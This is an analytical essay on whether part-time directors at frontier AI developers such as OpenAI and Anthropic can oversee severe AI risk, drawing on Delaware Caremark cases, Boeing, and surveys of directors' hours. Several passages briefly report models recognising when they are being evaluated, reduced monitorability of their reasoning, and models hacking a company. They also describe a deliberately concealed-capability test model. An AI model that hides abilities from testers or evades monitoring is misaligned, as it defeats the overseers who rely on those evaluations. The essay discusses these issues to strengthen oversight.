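# Whether part-time corporate boards can meaningfully oversee frontier AI risk

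## What corporate boards do and what frontier AI asks of them

Under company law, a board of directors oversees a company and its chief executive. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, as at most large American companies, most directors are outsiders who have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and get most of their information about the company from the managers they oversee. When those managers are about to do something that could cause severe harm, the board is the last body inside the company with the power to stop them. The question is whether these part-time directors can meaningfully oversee frontier AI risk, which is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

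American policy now relies on such boards. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Among other things, it calls for an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on a company's controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing the accord. The signatories have in effect promised that some directors will read the reports, so much depends on what those directors can do with them afterward.

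### Directors, committees and the board's year

Shareholders normally elect the directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in an account of its own governance that the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage the employees. Directors also approve the budget, the accounts, executives' pay and any very large transaction. They act as a group, by vote, so a single director can ask awkward questions but cannot give an employee an order.

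An executive director also works in the company's management, usually as chief executive. A non-executive director, more often called an outside director in the United States, serves part-time and has no management role. An independent director is a non-executive director who also has no material tie to the company or its managers. Stock exchanges define such ties in their listing rules. Nasdaq, for example, excludes anyone the company has employed in the past three years, or paid more than $120,000 in a single year of that period for anything other than board service. Because the definition covers only ties, a director can qualify as independent without knowing how the company's product works.

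Committees of perhaps three to five directors do much of the detailed work, meeting separately and reporting back to the full board. A listed company will usually have an audit committee for its accounts and financial controls, and separate committees for executive pay and for nominating directors. Large banks must also have a risk committee. Some committees can make decisions themselves, while others only advise the full board. This difference matters a lot for AI because it determines whether a safety committee can stop a release or only give advice about it.

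A board normally holds four regular meetings a year, one each quarter, and each takes a day or two, including committee sessions. It holds extra calls when something urgent arises, such as a takeover bid. The chair and the chief executive set the agenda. About a week before each meeting, directors receive the board papers, which the company's staff write and its executives approve. These can run to hundreds of pages. At the meeting, executives present and directors ask questions, and the outside directors usually spend part of the time talking without executives in the room. The main items recur on a fixed cycle: strategy, the budget, the annual accounts, the chief executive's performance and pay, and the shareholders' meeting.

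### How the part-time monitor became the standard

Boards have not always worked this way. *Board 3.0*, by the law professors Gilson and Gordon, describes an older model in which directors advised management, and a director who disagreed with management would resign rather than act. The law professor Melvin Eisenberg set out the alternative in *The Structure of the Corporation* in 1976. He started from the premise that outside directors have too little time and information to run a large company. They could instead choose the chief executive, monitor the results, and replace the chief executive if the results were bad. To do this, they had to be independent of the chief executive.

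Lawyers call this the monitoring board. It was designed from the outset for part-time directors, so their short hours are part of the design. American lawmakers and stock exchanges adopted it piecemeal, often after a scandal. The New York Stock Exchange began to require independent audit committees in 1978. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the exchanges then required independent majorities. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis of 2008. Gilson and Gordon argue that monitoring boards have repeatedly failed to monitor despite their talented members, and that lawmakers have responded each time by demanding still more of these boards.

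Gilson and Gordon argue that directors depend on management for information from inside the company, and so rely heavily on the share price to judge management's performance. The share price is little help in judging frontier AI risk, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, and a reckless release may well raise revenue for as long as nothing goes wrong. Gilson and Gordon were concerned with other problems, chiefly boards that could not credibly defend a company's strategy against activist hedge funds, and they propose an optional new kind of board with better-informed and better-staffed directors. But directors of an AI company also depend on management for facts, and probably more so, because so little of the important information is public.

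### What a frontier AI developer decides

A frontier developer makes several kinds of decision that could cause or prevent severe harm. It decides how much computing power to use in training a model, what data to train it on, and what behaviour to train it towards. It decides how much to use a new model inside the company, often before any customer sees it, for instance to write code and run experiments for the next model. It decides whether to release the model and to whom, whether that is the public, selected customers, or anyone who wants to download it. And it decides on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model itself. Only release comes close to having a single moment when a board could say yes or no. Engineers and managers make most of the other choices gradually, over weeks or months, and few of those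 choices would seem to need the board's attention at the time.

Specialists find the resulting risk hard to judge. Developers train these models rather than writing them line by line, so nobody has a full specification to check them against. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot easily prove that a model lacks one, because a better prompt or a new tool may bring it out later. The tests are also becoming less reliable. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed the week before, mention that AI systems have started to become aware of being evaluated. They also mention a drop in "monitorability" in one recent class of OpenAI models, which means that overseers can learn less about a model's conduct by reading the reasoning it writes as it works.

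Even someone who has spent years on these problems will give very wide estimates. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and joined the company's safety committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Much depends on how soon AI can do AI research without human help. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano called his forecast "extremely uncertain" and thought it could easily take several months or several years. A director with a background in retail or banking will not be able to narrow that range by studying the board papers more closely.

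### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Four bodies come up often in this debate. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), citing an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, reports that the committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's board has seven seats and oversees a company that went public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors.

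Many members of these bodies have, or recently had, demanding work elsewhere. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune (2025) gave examples from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health; the committee then had four members. Christiano is keeping a post as a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the trustees in October as the heads of a global health organisation and a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when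 its holder left to become an Anthropic executive.

The directors whom the Trust elects have similar backgrounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists three as of 7 October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, a drug-company executive. None is an AI researcher. When Narasimhan joined earlier that year, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still vacant in October, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

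Outsiders disagree about how much these bodies could do against a determined management. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' campaign site, says only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the attorney general's agreement gives stronger protection than earlier plans did, but says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, states that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, though nobody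 outside knows whether they would.

It is also unclear how often a hard decision would reach the directors. Under OpenAI's published framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, the chief executive or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule at Anthropic that such a decision should go to the board.

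### Two views of the part-time board

Sceptics argue that part-time directors lack the time, expertise and information to oversee frontier AI. Someone who runs another organisation and gives the board a few days a quarter cannot keep up with a company whose products change from month to month. Few directors could tell a good safety test from a poor one, and they see what management chooses to show them. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the safety committee that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This is presumably true, and it means that a director learns of a risk only if someone reports it upwards. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models, and that these went unheeded, months before the company's models hacked the startup Hugging Face. Gilson and Gordon, writing about public companies in general,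 describe the monitoring director as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

Defenders of the part-time board reply that its job is process oversight. The directors of a drug company, for example, check that it has sound procedures, that the people who apply them have real authority and no reason to cut corners, and that bad news reaches the board. They do not re-run its clinical trials. In substantive oversight, directors form their own judgement on whether a particular model or decision is safe enough. An intelligent outsider who cannot run a test can still ask who ran the tests, who could overrule the testers, and what result would have delayed the launch. Distance may even help, since an outsider's career depends less on the launch date.

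The White House accord provides for process oversight, with a committee to review progress reports. OpenAI's committee can halt a model that has passed the company's own thresholds. This power goes beyond process oversight, because directors who use it need their own reason to think the thresholds are wrong. The two camps probably disagree most deeply about whether anyone can tell a sound procedure from a hollow one without understanding what the procedure tests.

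The word "meaningful" is also ambiguous, because people use it for at least three different achievements. The first is preventing a bad decision, which requires directors to hear of the decision before it is final, recognise it as bad, and have the power to block it. The second is improving the process so that managers make fewer bad decisions, for example by ordering better tests or giving the head of safety a direct line to the board. A board that does this well may never visibly refuse anything, so its success is hard to detect from outside. The third is replacing the chief executive, the power Eisenberg put at the centre of the design. OpenAI's board used this power in November 2023, but the dismissed chief executive returned within days. Replacing a chief executive requires directors to judge a person rather than a model, so it suits generalists best, but it is a drastic response to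 a single doubtful release.

A board could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who sits on Anthropic's board, but it influences any particular model only indirectly. The evidence is just as uneven. The discussion below covers, in order, the legal and economic case for overseeing process, surveys of directors' hours, statistical studies of overcommitted directors, minutes and votes, the experience of bank supervisors, the AI companies' own rules and release records, court testimony about OpenAI, and experiments on how non-specialists judge between experts. It then turns to proposals for reform and ways of measuring how good a board is.

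## The argument for overseeing process and incentives instead of technology

Defenders of the part-time board can start from the distinction between decision management and decision control. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) uses it to explain why large organisations survive even though the people who run them bear little of the financial result. The paper splits a decision into four steps. Someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone measures how it went and sets the rewards. Proposing and carrying out, which the same people usually do, make up decision management, while the other two steps make up decision control.

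Their hypothesis is that such organisations survive by having different people manage and control each decision. They mention an auditing rule that whoever sends out the bills should not also record customers' payments. The rule makes theft harder even if the person recording the payments is bad at billing. The same separation extends up to the board, which can hire, dismiss and pay senior managers, and approve and monitor their important decisions.

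Defenders of the part-time board also assume that control takes less specialist knowledge than management. A manager proposing a large training run has to know what is technically possible, while a director deciding whether to approve it needs answers to more ordinary questions, such as who checked the plan, whether the checkers stood to gain by saying yes, and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Someone who has run a hospital or a bank has asked such questions for years. Fama and Jensen come close to this assumption when they suggest that outside directors want a reputation as experts in decision control. They expect these directors to settle disagreements between managers and to handle matters where managers have an obvious conflict of interest, such as their own pay.

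But Fama and Jensen's argument does not include the premise, and some of what they write counts against it. They argue that in a complex organisation the detailed knowledge needed for control is scattered among many insiders, so much of the control has to happen below the board. They also expect inside managers to be the most influential directors, because insiders know the most. In their theory, shareholders can tolerate this because an outsider can always buy the shares and replace a failing board. No hostile bidder could do that at Anthropic, where the co-founders hold a majority of the general votes, or at OpenAI, whose business the OpenAI Foundation controls. Even if a takeover were possible, it would protect only the shareholders. Fama and Jensen therefore give a good reason to separate oversight from development, but they leave open how much the overseers must know.

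### What Delaware judges ask of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's judges have arrived at a similar division of labour. The leading case, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken the rules for medical providers. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and the two sides reached a settlement. Allen, the judge, approved it and found that the directors appeared to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed. The case matters because of what Allen wrote about directors in general.

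Under the *Caremark* duty, as quoted in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), directors must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is "in concept and design adequate" to bring them the right information in time. They don't need detailed information about every aspect of the business. *Stone v. Ritter*, decided after *Caremark*, settled that directors breach this duty if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both count as bad faith, which is a form of disloyalty and much worse than carelessness.

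Strine was writing about Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream. In 2015 listeria contaminated its products, three people died, and the company recalled everything it sold. According to the complaint, whose facts a court must accept at this early stage, managers had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the directors had heard about none of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, paid for audits and received regular visits from government inspectors. Strine answered that this showed only what managers had done, and let the suit go ahead. He held that directors must at least "try" to set up their own system for learning about the company's central risks.

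Two years later the judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it, so directors heard what managers chose to send them. Zurn let that suit proceed too. Zurn (2026) later recounted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the parties settled for a payment of $237.5 million to the company and reforms that included a board committee for aerospace safety and a new safety organisation reporting to it.

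Neither judge asked directors to assess the engineering. Nobody faulted Blue Bell's directors for not understanding how listeria survives in a drain, or Boeing's for not finding the fault in the flight-control software. Strine wrote that the court was "not examining the effectiveness" of any reporting system after the fact. A generalist with a few days a quarter could easily have done what the directors failed to do.

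### Whether the duty reaches frontier AI

No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by mid-May 2026, when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reviewed the question in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Legal scholars expect the existing doctrine to continue. Matera (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the doctrine has always centred on information. Matera also argues, in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), that AI does not change the standard of bad faith, only how directors show their good faith. Showing good faith may become harder because software increasingly selects which risks reach the board. Bongiorno and colleagues likewise think that opaque models complicate internal monitoring.

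These writers mostly have in mind ordinary companies that use AI. A frontier developer looks more like Blue Bell, since almost everything it sells depends on one kind of product. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso, lawyers who advise companies, interpret the duty as covering AI wherever it is a mission-critical risk. It is hard to see how severe harm from a developer's own models would not qualify.

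Caremark cases usually depend on a broken law, though, and Blue Bell operated under detailed federal sanitation rules. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains that directors have discretion over business risks but none over whether to obey the law. A very dangerous model could still be lawful to release, and if directors discussed the danger and accepted it, a court would probably treat that as a business judgement. Directors also have less guidance on AI risk than on accounting. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that existing rules prescribe an audit committee's charter and membership, so directors who comply can be fairly sure that no court will find that they utterly failed at oversight.

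### What a board can do without judging the technology

The process view gives directors four main tools. The first they would use is a risk limit. Before a model exists, the board decides what test result would stop its release. The limit is easy to set at that point because there is no launch date to defend and no revenue at stake. If managers later want to relax it, they have to ask the board, and directors can learn something from the request even if they cannot follow the technical reasons. The Federal Reserve draws a similar line between the duties of a bank's board and those of its managers. Somebody with technical knowledge still has to propose a sensible limit, so this tool does not fully remove the need for expertise.

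Directors set the chief executive's pay and can make part of it depend on safety. Microsoft offers a precedent in cybersecurity. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. But protecting systems from hackers covers only part of frontier AI risk. Bonuses also have little influence on a founder whose shares are worth billions and rise with every successful launch. Promotion may matter more, at least below the top, because staff will notice whether an executive who delayed a release for safety reasons gets the next big job or leaves.

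Directors can also open a protected channel for staff concerns. Fama and Jensen argue that people who work together learn a great deal about one another with almost no effort, and that their superiors have no other way to get that information. A board should therefore seek out what lower-level managers know about the people at the top. Fama and Jensen also expect companies to protect top managers who inform the board, by requiring the board's consent to any dismissal. At an AI developer, this would mean the chief executive could not dismiss the head of safety without the board's consent. The protection would have to extend well below that level to help people like Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company had dismissed them.

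A reporting channel can become less effective even if nobody closes it. Boeing's Speak Up programme let employees raise safety concerns in confidence, and the company's directors received regular updates on it. Zurn records that, according to one update, the number of reports fell in 2023. The fall could mean that there was less to report or that employees had stopped believing that reporting did any good. To find out which, a director would have had to talk to people on the factory floor.

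The board's other controls depend on its power to dismiss the chief executive, since a chief executive who expects no consequences can ignore a limit or deprive a reporting channel of information or resources. A generalist director can use this power with some confidence, because concealment and broken promises look much the same in any industry.

### A release that passes a flawed test

A hypothetical case shows how much these tools can do. Suppose a developer will not release any model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A year ago its board approved a maximum score of 50% on a set of test questions. The new model scores 31%. The testers report to the head of safety, who has no stake in the launch date and signs the result. An outside firm confirms that the staff followed the written protocol. The board's safety committee receives the papers a week in advance,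 asks whether anyone objected, hears that nobody did, and allows the release.

Everybody followed the procedure, but the test was weak. The testers asked the model each question once, in plain words, and gave it no tools. A determined user with web search and a few days to experiment could have got it to 65%.

With process oversight, the committee would have caught many other failures, such as a missing test, a limit that moved after the result came in, or a tester whose bonus depended on the launch. If an employee had had doubts, the committee might well have heard them. But it missed the failure that mattered, which was that the 31% figure did not measure what the directors thought it did. Safety-linked pay could even have made this worse, because an executive whose bonus depends on a score below 50% has no reason to look for better prompts.

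A defender of process oversight can fairly reply that directors could ask for a better procedure without learning any biology. They could pay a separate team to push the score as high as possible, and require managers to report the highest score anyone obtained by any method. A director who sees 31% from one team and 65% from another doesn't need scientific training to stop the launch. This is a strong reply, and it means that process oversight can address more technical questions than critics tend to allow.

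The reply works less well when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose that each of two teams would miss a dangerous ability one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25, and the second team is well worth its cost. If both use a method with the same blind spot, they will miss it together one time in five, and the second team adds only reassurance. The board sees two clean reports in either case, and someone has to understand how the tests work to know which case it is in. AI systems that can tell when they are being tested, which Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter, could produce this kind of shared error.

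### Boeing's door plug and the problem of ritual

Events at Boeing have since come close to a real test of the process view. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off one of its 737s at about 15,000 feet and injured several people. Investigators found that bolts were missing. According to Larkin and colleagues, workers had removed them to repair a defect and had not put them back, and nobody had recorded the removal.

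By then the board had nearly everything it had lacked before the crashes. It met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, according to Zurn. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors received reports on unapproved parts, poor recordkeeping and repairs to earlier defects, so they knew about the general kinds of failure that led to the accident. They could not have learned about these particular bolts from any report, because the workers had left no record to pass up.

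The case suggests that a board can receive excellent reporting on a risk and still have little control over it. One accident does not show that the oversight was worthless, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. The case also does not clearly favour directors with technical expertise. The bolts were missing even though the safety committee consisted of independent directors with long experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety.

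Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors had come to check an organisation's systems of control more than the work itself. Organisations then learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and outsiders are reassured even if the work has not improved. Blue Bell fits this description. In September 2014, the year of the ten positive tests, a manager told the board that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. According to the complaint, the directors heard nothing else about food safety before the recall.

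If Power is right, the process view has a serious problem, because a sound procedure and an empty ritual produce the same signed forms, and a director who knows nothing about the technology has only the forms to go on. An AI safety committee could receive longer documents every quarter, with more tests and signatures, and feel increasingly well informed while the tests became less reliable.

Defenders can partly answer this objection, because directors can check how a procedure works in practice as well as its paperwork. They can ask when a test result last delayed a launch. They can also ask testers to write down their predictions beforehand, then compare these with what happened. Best of all, they can have someone plant a fault. Boeing deliberately left debris on aircraft on its assembly lines to see whether inspectors would find it. An AI developer could train a model to conceal a dangerous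 ability, give it to testers who have not been told, and report to the board how often they find it. Directors would not need a technical background to understand the result. Planted faults only test whether testers can find kinds of fault that somebody has already imagined, which is a real limitation for a technology that keeps producing new ones. A board would still learn much more from such trials than from counting signatures.

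### The distance between good faith and good oversight

The legal support for the process view is also weaker than it looks. Zurn dismissed the suit over the door plug in August 2026. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises boards explain that even gross negligence would not have made the directors liable, because they would have had to know they were failing in their duty. A warning counts against them only if it was "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that followed. This condition could matter a great deal for AI, since the board papers may contain no close precedent for the first disaster of its kind.

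Judges do sometimes allow claims to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes one about sexual misconduct that was allowed to proceed in January. The Blue Bell case went to trial, which ended in late March 2026. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) forecast that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting had caused surprise in court. If directors who heard almost nothing about listeria can expect to win, the Caremark duty cannot be what makes a board effective.

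Defenders of the present liability rule can point out that courts decide when directors should be personally liable, which is a different question from how directors ought to behave. Judges rule with hindsight, and a stricter rule would tempt them to treat every disaster as proof of neglect. It could also lead directors to ask for fewer reports, for fear that the reports would be used against them. The shareholders in the second Boeing suit cited many reports to the board as warnings that directors had ignored, and Zurn objected that this would turn Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". But the present rule encourages directors to build up a thick file of reports that will protect them in court whether or not anyone has learned anything from it.

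Defenders also doubt that technical directors would do better. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, warns that the other directors may defer too much to a designated AI expert and stop asking questions of their own. Delaware law already allows directors to rely in good faith on officers and outside advisers, so a board can get expertise without appointing an expert as a director. This is sensible advice for a supermarket chain or an insurer, but the paper accepts that AI is so fundamental to a very small percentage of companies that their boards do need an expert. Frontier developers must be among those companies. Boeing's shareholders seem to have taken a similar view of aircraft expertise. When they settled their first suit, they got the company to agree that at least three of its directors would have some knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, which went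 beyond what any judge had asked for.

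## How much time directors have: evidence from surveys

Expertise in aviation or AI does little good if a director has no time to use it. Lack of time is also the easiest of the sceptics' complaints to check, because recruitment firms and directors' associations regularly ask directors how many hours they work. Directors of American public companies report spending an average of between 240 and 320 hours a year on each board, or six to eight full working weeks.

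The low end of that range comes from a survey of 751 American directors by Spencer Stuart (2024), a firm that recruits directors. Of those surveyed, 61% sat on public company boards. Public company directors reported an average of 242 hours a year, and private company directors reported 148. These totals include meetings, preparation, conversations with managers and other directors between meetings, and travel. A director who flies across the country four times a year could easily spend 40 hours traveling, though some of that time will be spent reading board papers.

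Spencer Stuart had reported 321 hours for public company directors the year before. Directors' workload almost certainly did not fall by a quarter in one year, and 70% of directors in the 2024 survey thought their hours had increased. The earlier figure came from a follow-up survey of only 95 directors, who answered for their most complex board, and the firm warns against comparing the two years.

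The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body, has found a similar rise over a longer period. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors' time rose from under 250 hours a year to over 300 in a decade. In *Time Commitment*, a survey by Egon Zehnder, another recruitment firm, most respondents put a single directorship at 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

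All of these hours are self-reported. Directors rarely keep timesheets, and they have some reason to round up, since long hours help to justify their fees. Those who answer surveys may also be more diligent than those who don't. Very few respondents come from companies that resemble a frontier AI developer. NACD's latest survey of public company boards (2026) had 192 respondents, 92% of them independent directors. Of the 159 who gave a sector, about 14 (9%) were in information technology or communications.

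The surveys cannot establish whether a typical director works 240 or 300 hours a year, and they give no figure for AI companies, but they do show the approximate scale. An average of 242 hours a year is seven or eight working days a quarter, which is more than some sceptics assume. Even 321 hours is only about a sixth of a full-time job.

### Meetings and agendas

Davis estimates in *Closing the Information Gap* that directors meet eight to twelve times a year, presumably including calls outside the regular quarterly cycle. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* gives a range of two to nearly thirty meetings a year for S&P 500 companies, with the extra ones often due to a merger, an investigation or the sudden departure of a chief executive. The number of meetings is a poor guide to how much a board does in them. Davis, who advised a committee that investigated the carmaker Nissan, mentions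 the committee's finding that board meetings under former chairman Carlos Ghosn lasted 19 minutes on average.

In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% of directors were satisfied that their meetings could cover the relevant topics. But 41% wanted more discussion of AI, which tied with talent and ranked behind only strategy and the choice of the next chief executive. Several complained that management presentations took up too much of the meeting. One wrote that the board reached "the real meaty issues" only in the closed session, which had a minor slot on the agenda.

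Much of the time boards spend on AI probably has little to do with safety. In an NACD survey, 76% of directors expected AI investments to definitely or probably be part of their company's growth strategy for 2026 (van der Oord and Sikora, 2025, *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution*). Other boards barely discuss AI. In a McKinsey survey cited in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, nearly one in three directors said AI was not on the agenda, and 66% said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of it. Axios also cites an NACD report in which 6% of boards had a committee dedicated to AI.

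A frontier developer's board must discuss AI at every meeting, since the company sells little else. The relevant measure is how much of that discussion concerns severe harm rather than revenue, computing power and competitors. None of these surveys measures the share of meeting time spent on risk or on AI, so anyone who uses such a figure has to assume it.

The surveys also provide little evidence about whether directors spend their hours when oversight is most needed. In McKinsey's panel discussion *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Deneen DeFiore contrasts quarterly risk reports with AI principles that a company may need to revisit weekly or even daily. DeFiore, who heads information security at United Airlines and chairs another company's risk committee, was talking about companies that use AI rather than develop it.

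### The British standard for bank directors

After several British banks failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis, the UK government asked the banker David Walker to examine how their boards had worked. The Walker Review (2009) recommended that several of a major bank's non-executive directors commit at least 30 to 36 days a year to the role, and that their letters of appointment state this. It accepted that some would have to limit their other board seats as a result.

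At eight hours a day, Walker's minimum is 240 to 288 hours. The average director of an American public company now reports working about that much, though most of these companies could not bring down an economy. If directors of frontier AI developers work ordinary hours, they would roughly meet the standard Walker set for banks in 2009. This gives some support to the case for part-time boards, but Walker's standard was a minimum, and it was set for companies whose main risks were financial.

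Walker asked much more of the chair, who was to give the bank around two-thirds of a working year, or about 1,300 hours if a full-time year is 2,000. Most of Egon Zehnder's respondents put a chair's job at 40 to 60 days, or 320 to 480 hours. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president, according to its prospectus, so she has plenty of time for the company. But Walker wanted a chair from outside management who would lead the other directors in challenging executives.

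### What else the AI companies' directors do

Several outside directors of AI developers have demanding jobs elsewhere. Vas Narasimhan, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected to Anthropic's board, is chief executive of Novartis, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026. Yasmin Razavi, the director elected by preferred shareholders, works at the investment firm Spark Capital. Reed Hastings no longer runs Netflix, but Reuters' *Netflix co-founder and former CEO Reed Hastings joins Anthropic board* (2025) reported that he also sat on Bloomberg's board. All three were still on Anthropic's board in early October.

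Jay Kreps was chief executive of the software company Confluent while serving as a director of Anthropic. Kreps resigned from the board in May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. If so, the board lost a director because of an outside job, which is worse than losing some of the director's hours.

Kolter and Christiano hold other posts besides their seats on OpenAI's safety committee, and the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors have other posts too. Stubbs works at Harvard and, Kahn reports, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

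An average directorship takes under five hours a week, which a serving chief executive can find in a normal week but less easily in an emergency. If an AI model behaves alarmingly in the same week that a drug trial goes wrong, a director who runs the drug company has to choose between them, and the drug company's shareholders will expect to come first. Statistical studies of whether directors with several boards monitor worse usually count board seats, not clashes like this.

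Palazzolo's chart shows Anthropic with about 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. A director's hours cannot grow tenfold to match, so each hour now has to cover far more activity.

### A time budget for model releases

As a rough calculation, suppose a director works 250 hours a year, spends 15% of them on AI safety, and has twelve releases to consider. That gives 37.5 hours for safety, or just over three hours per release.

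Suppose each release comes with a 250-page system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. At two minutes a page, which is quick for technical material, the card would take eight hours and twenty minutes to read. The director would get through a little over a third of it and have no time left to ask questions.

The survey figures can replace the assumed 250 hours, but the 15% share, the twelve releases, the length of the card and the reading speed remain assumptions. The table also assumes, generously, that directors spend all their safety time on releases.

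| Source of the yearly hours | Hours a year | Hours on AI safety (15%, assumed) | Hours per release (12, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart, 2024, private companies | 148 | 22 | 1.9 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024, public companies | 242 | 36 | 3.0 |
| Sikora, independent directors (lower bound) | 300 | 45 | 3.8 |
| Spencer Stuart, 2023, public companies | 321 | 48 | 4.0 |

The choice of survey therefore makes little difference to the conclusion. Reading all twelve cards would take 100 hours, or 41% of the time of a director who works 242 hours a year. To keep the reading to the 15% share, a director would have to work about 670 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job.

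The number of releases matters more. Many releases are small updates, and a board could decide to look closely at only the three most consequential. The director with 36 hours for safety would then have twelve hours for each, enough to read the card and spend most of an afternoon on questions. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which releases are consequential. If managers decide, how well the directors use their time depends on how well the managers choose.

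Boards could also ask directors to work more hours. Sikora sees a practical limit to this, because a director who spends much more time on a company starts to raise questions about independence. The worry is reasonable, since someone who is in the building every week will make friends there and may come to share management's view of the launch date. But most directors work far too few hours for this to be a problem, and a frontier developer could presumably double its directors' hours before they became hard to distinguish from staff.

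### How a committee changes the sum

A specialised committee concentrates the work on fewer people. Guy Gecht, another member of McKinsey's panel and chair of the electronics company Logitech, recommends technology committees because a smaller group can look more deeply at how the company is reducing a risk.

Audit committees offer the best evidence of how much time directors give to committee work, because directors spend more time on them than on the other main committees. In Spencer Stuart's 2023 survey, 370 public company directors estimated their monthly hours on the audit committee of their most demanding board. Some 43% estimated six hours or more, including 18% who estimated ten or more.

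If each member of a safety committee works ten hours a month, like members of the busiest audit committees, and one release arrives each month, each member can read the whole card and have an hour and forty minutes left. At six hours a month, no member can finish the card. Committee members have two or three times as long per release as ordinary directors, which is a large improvement, but ordinary directors have very little time.

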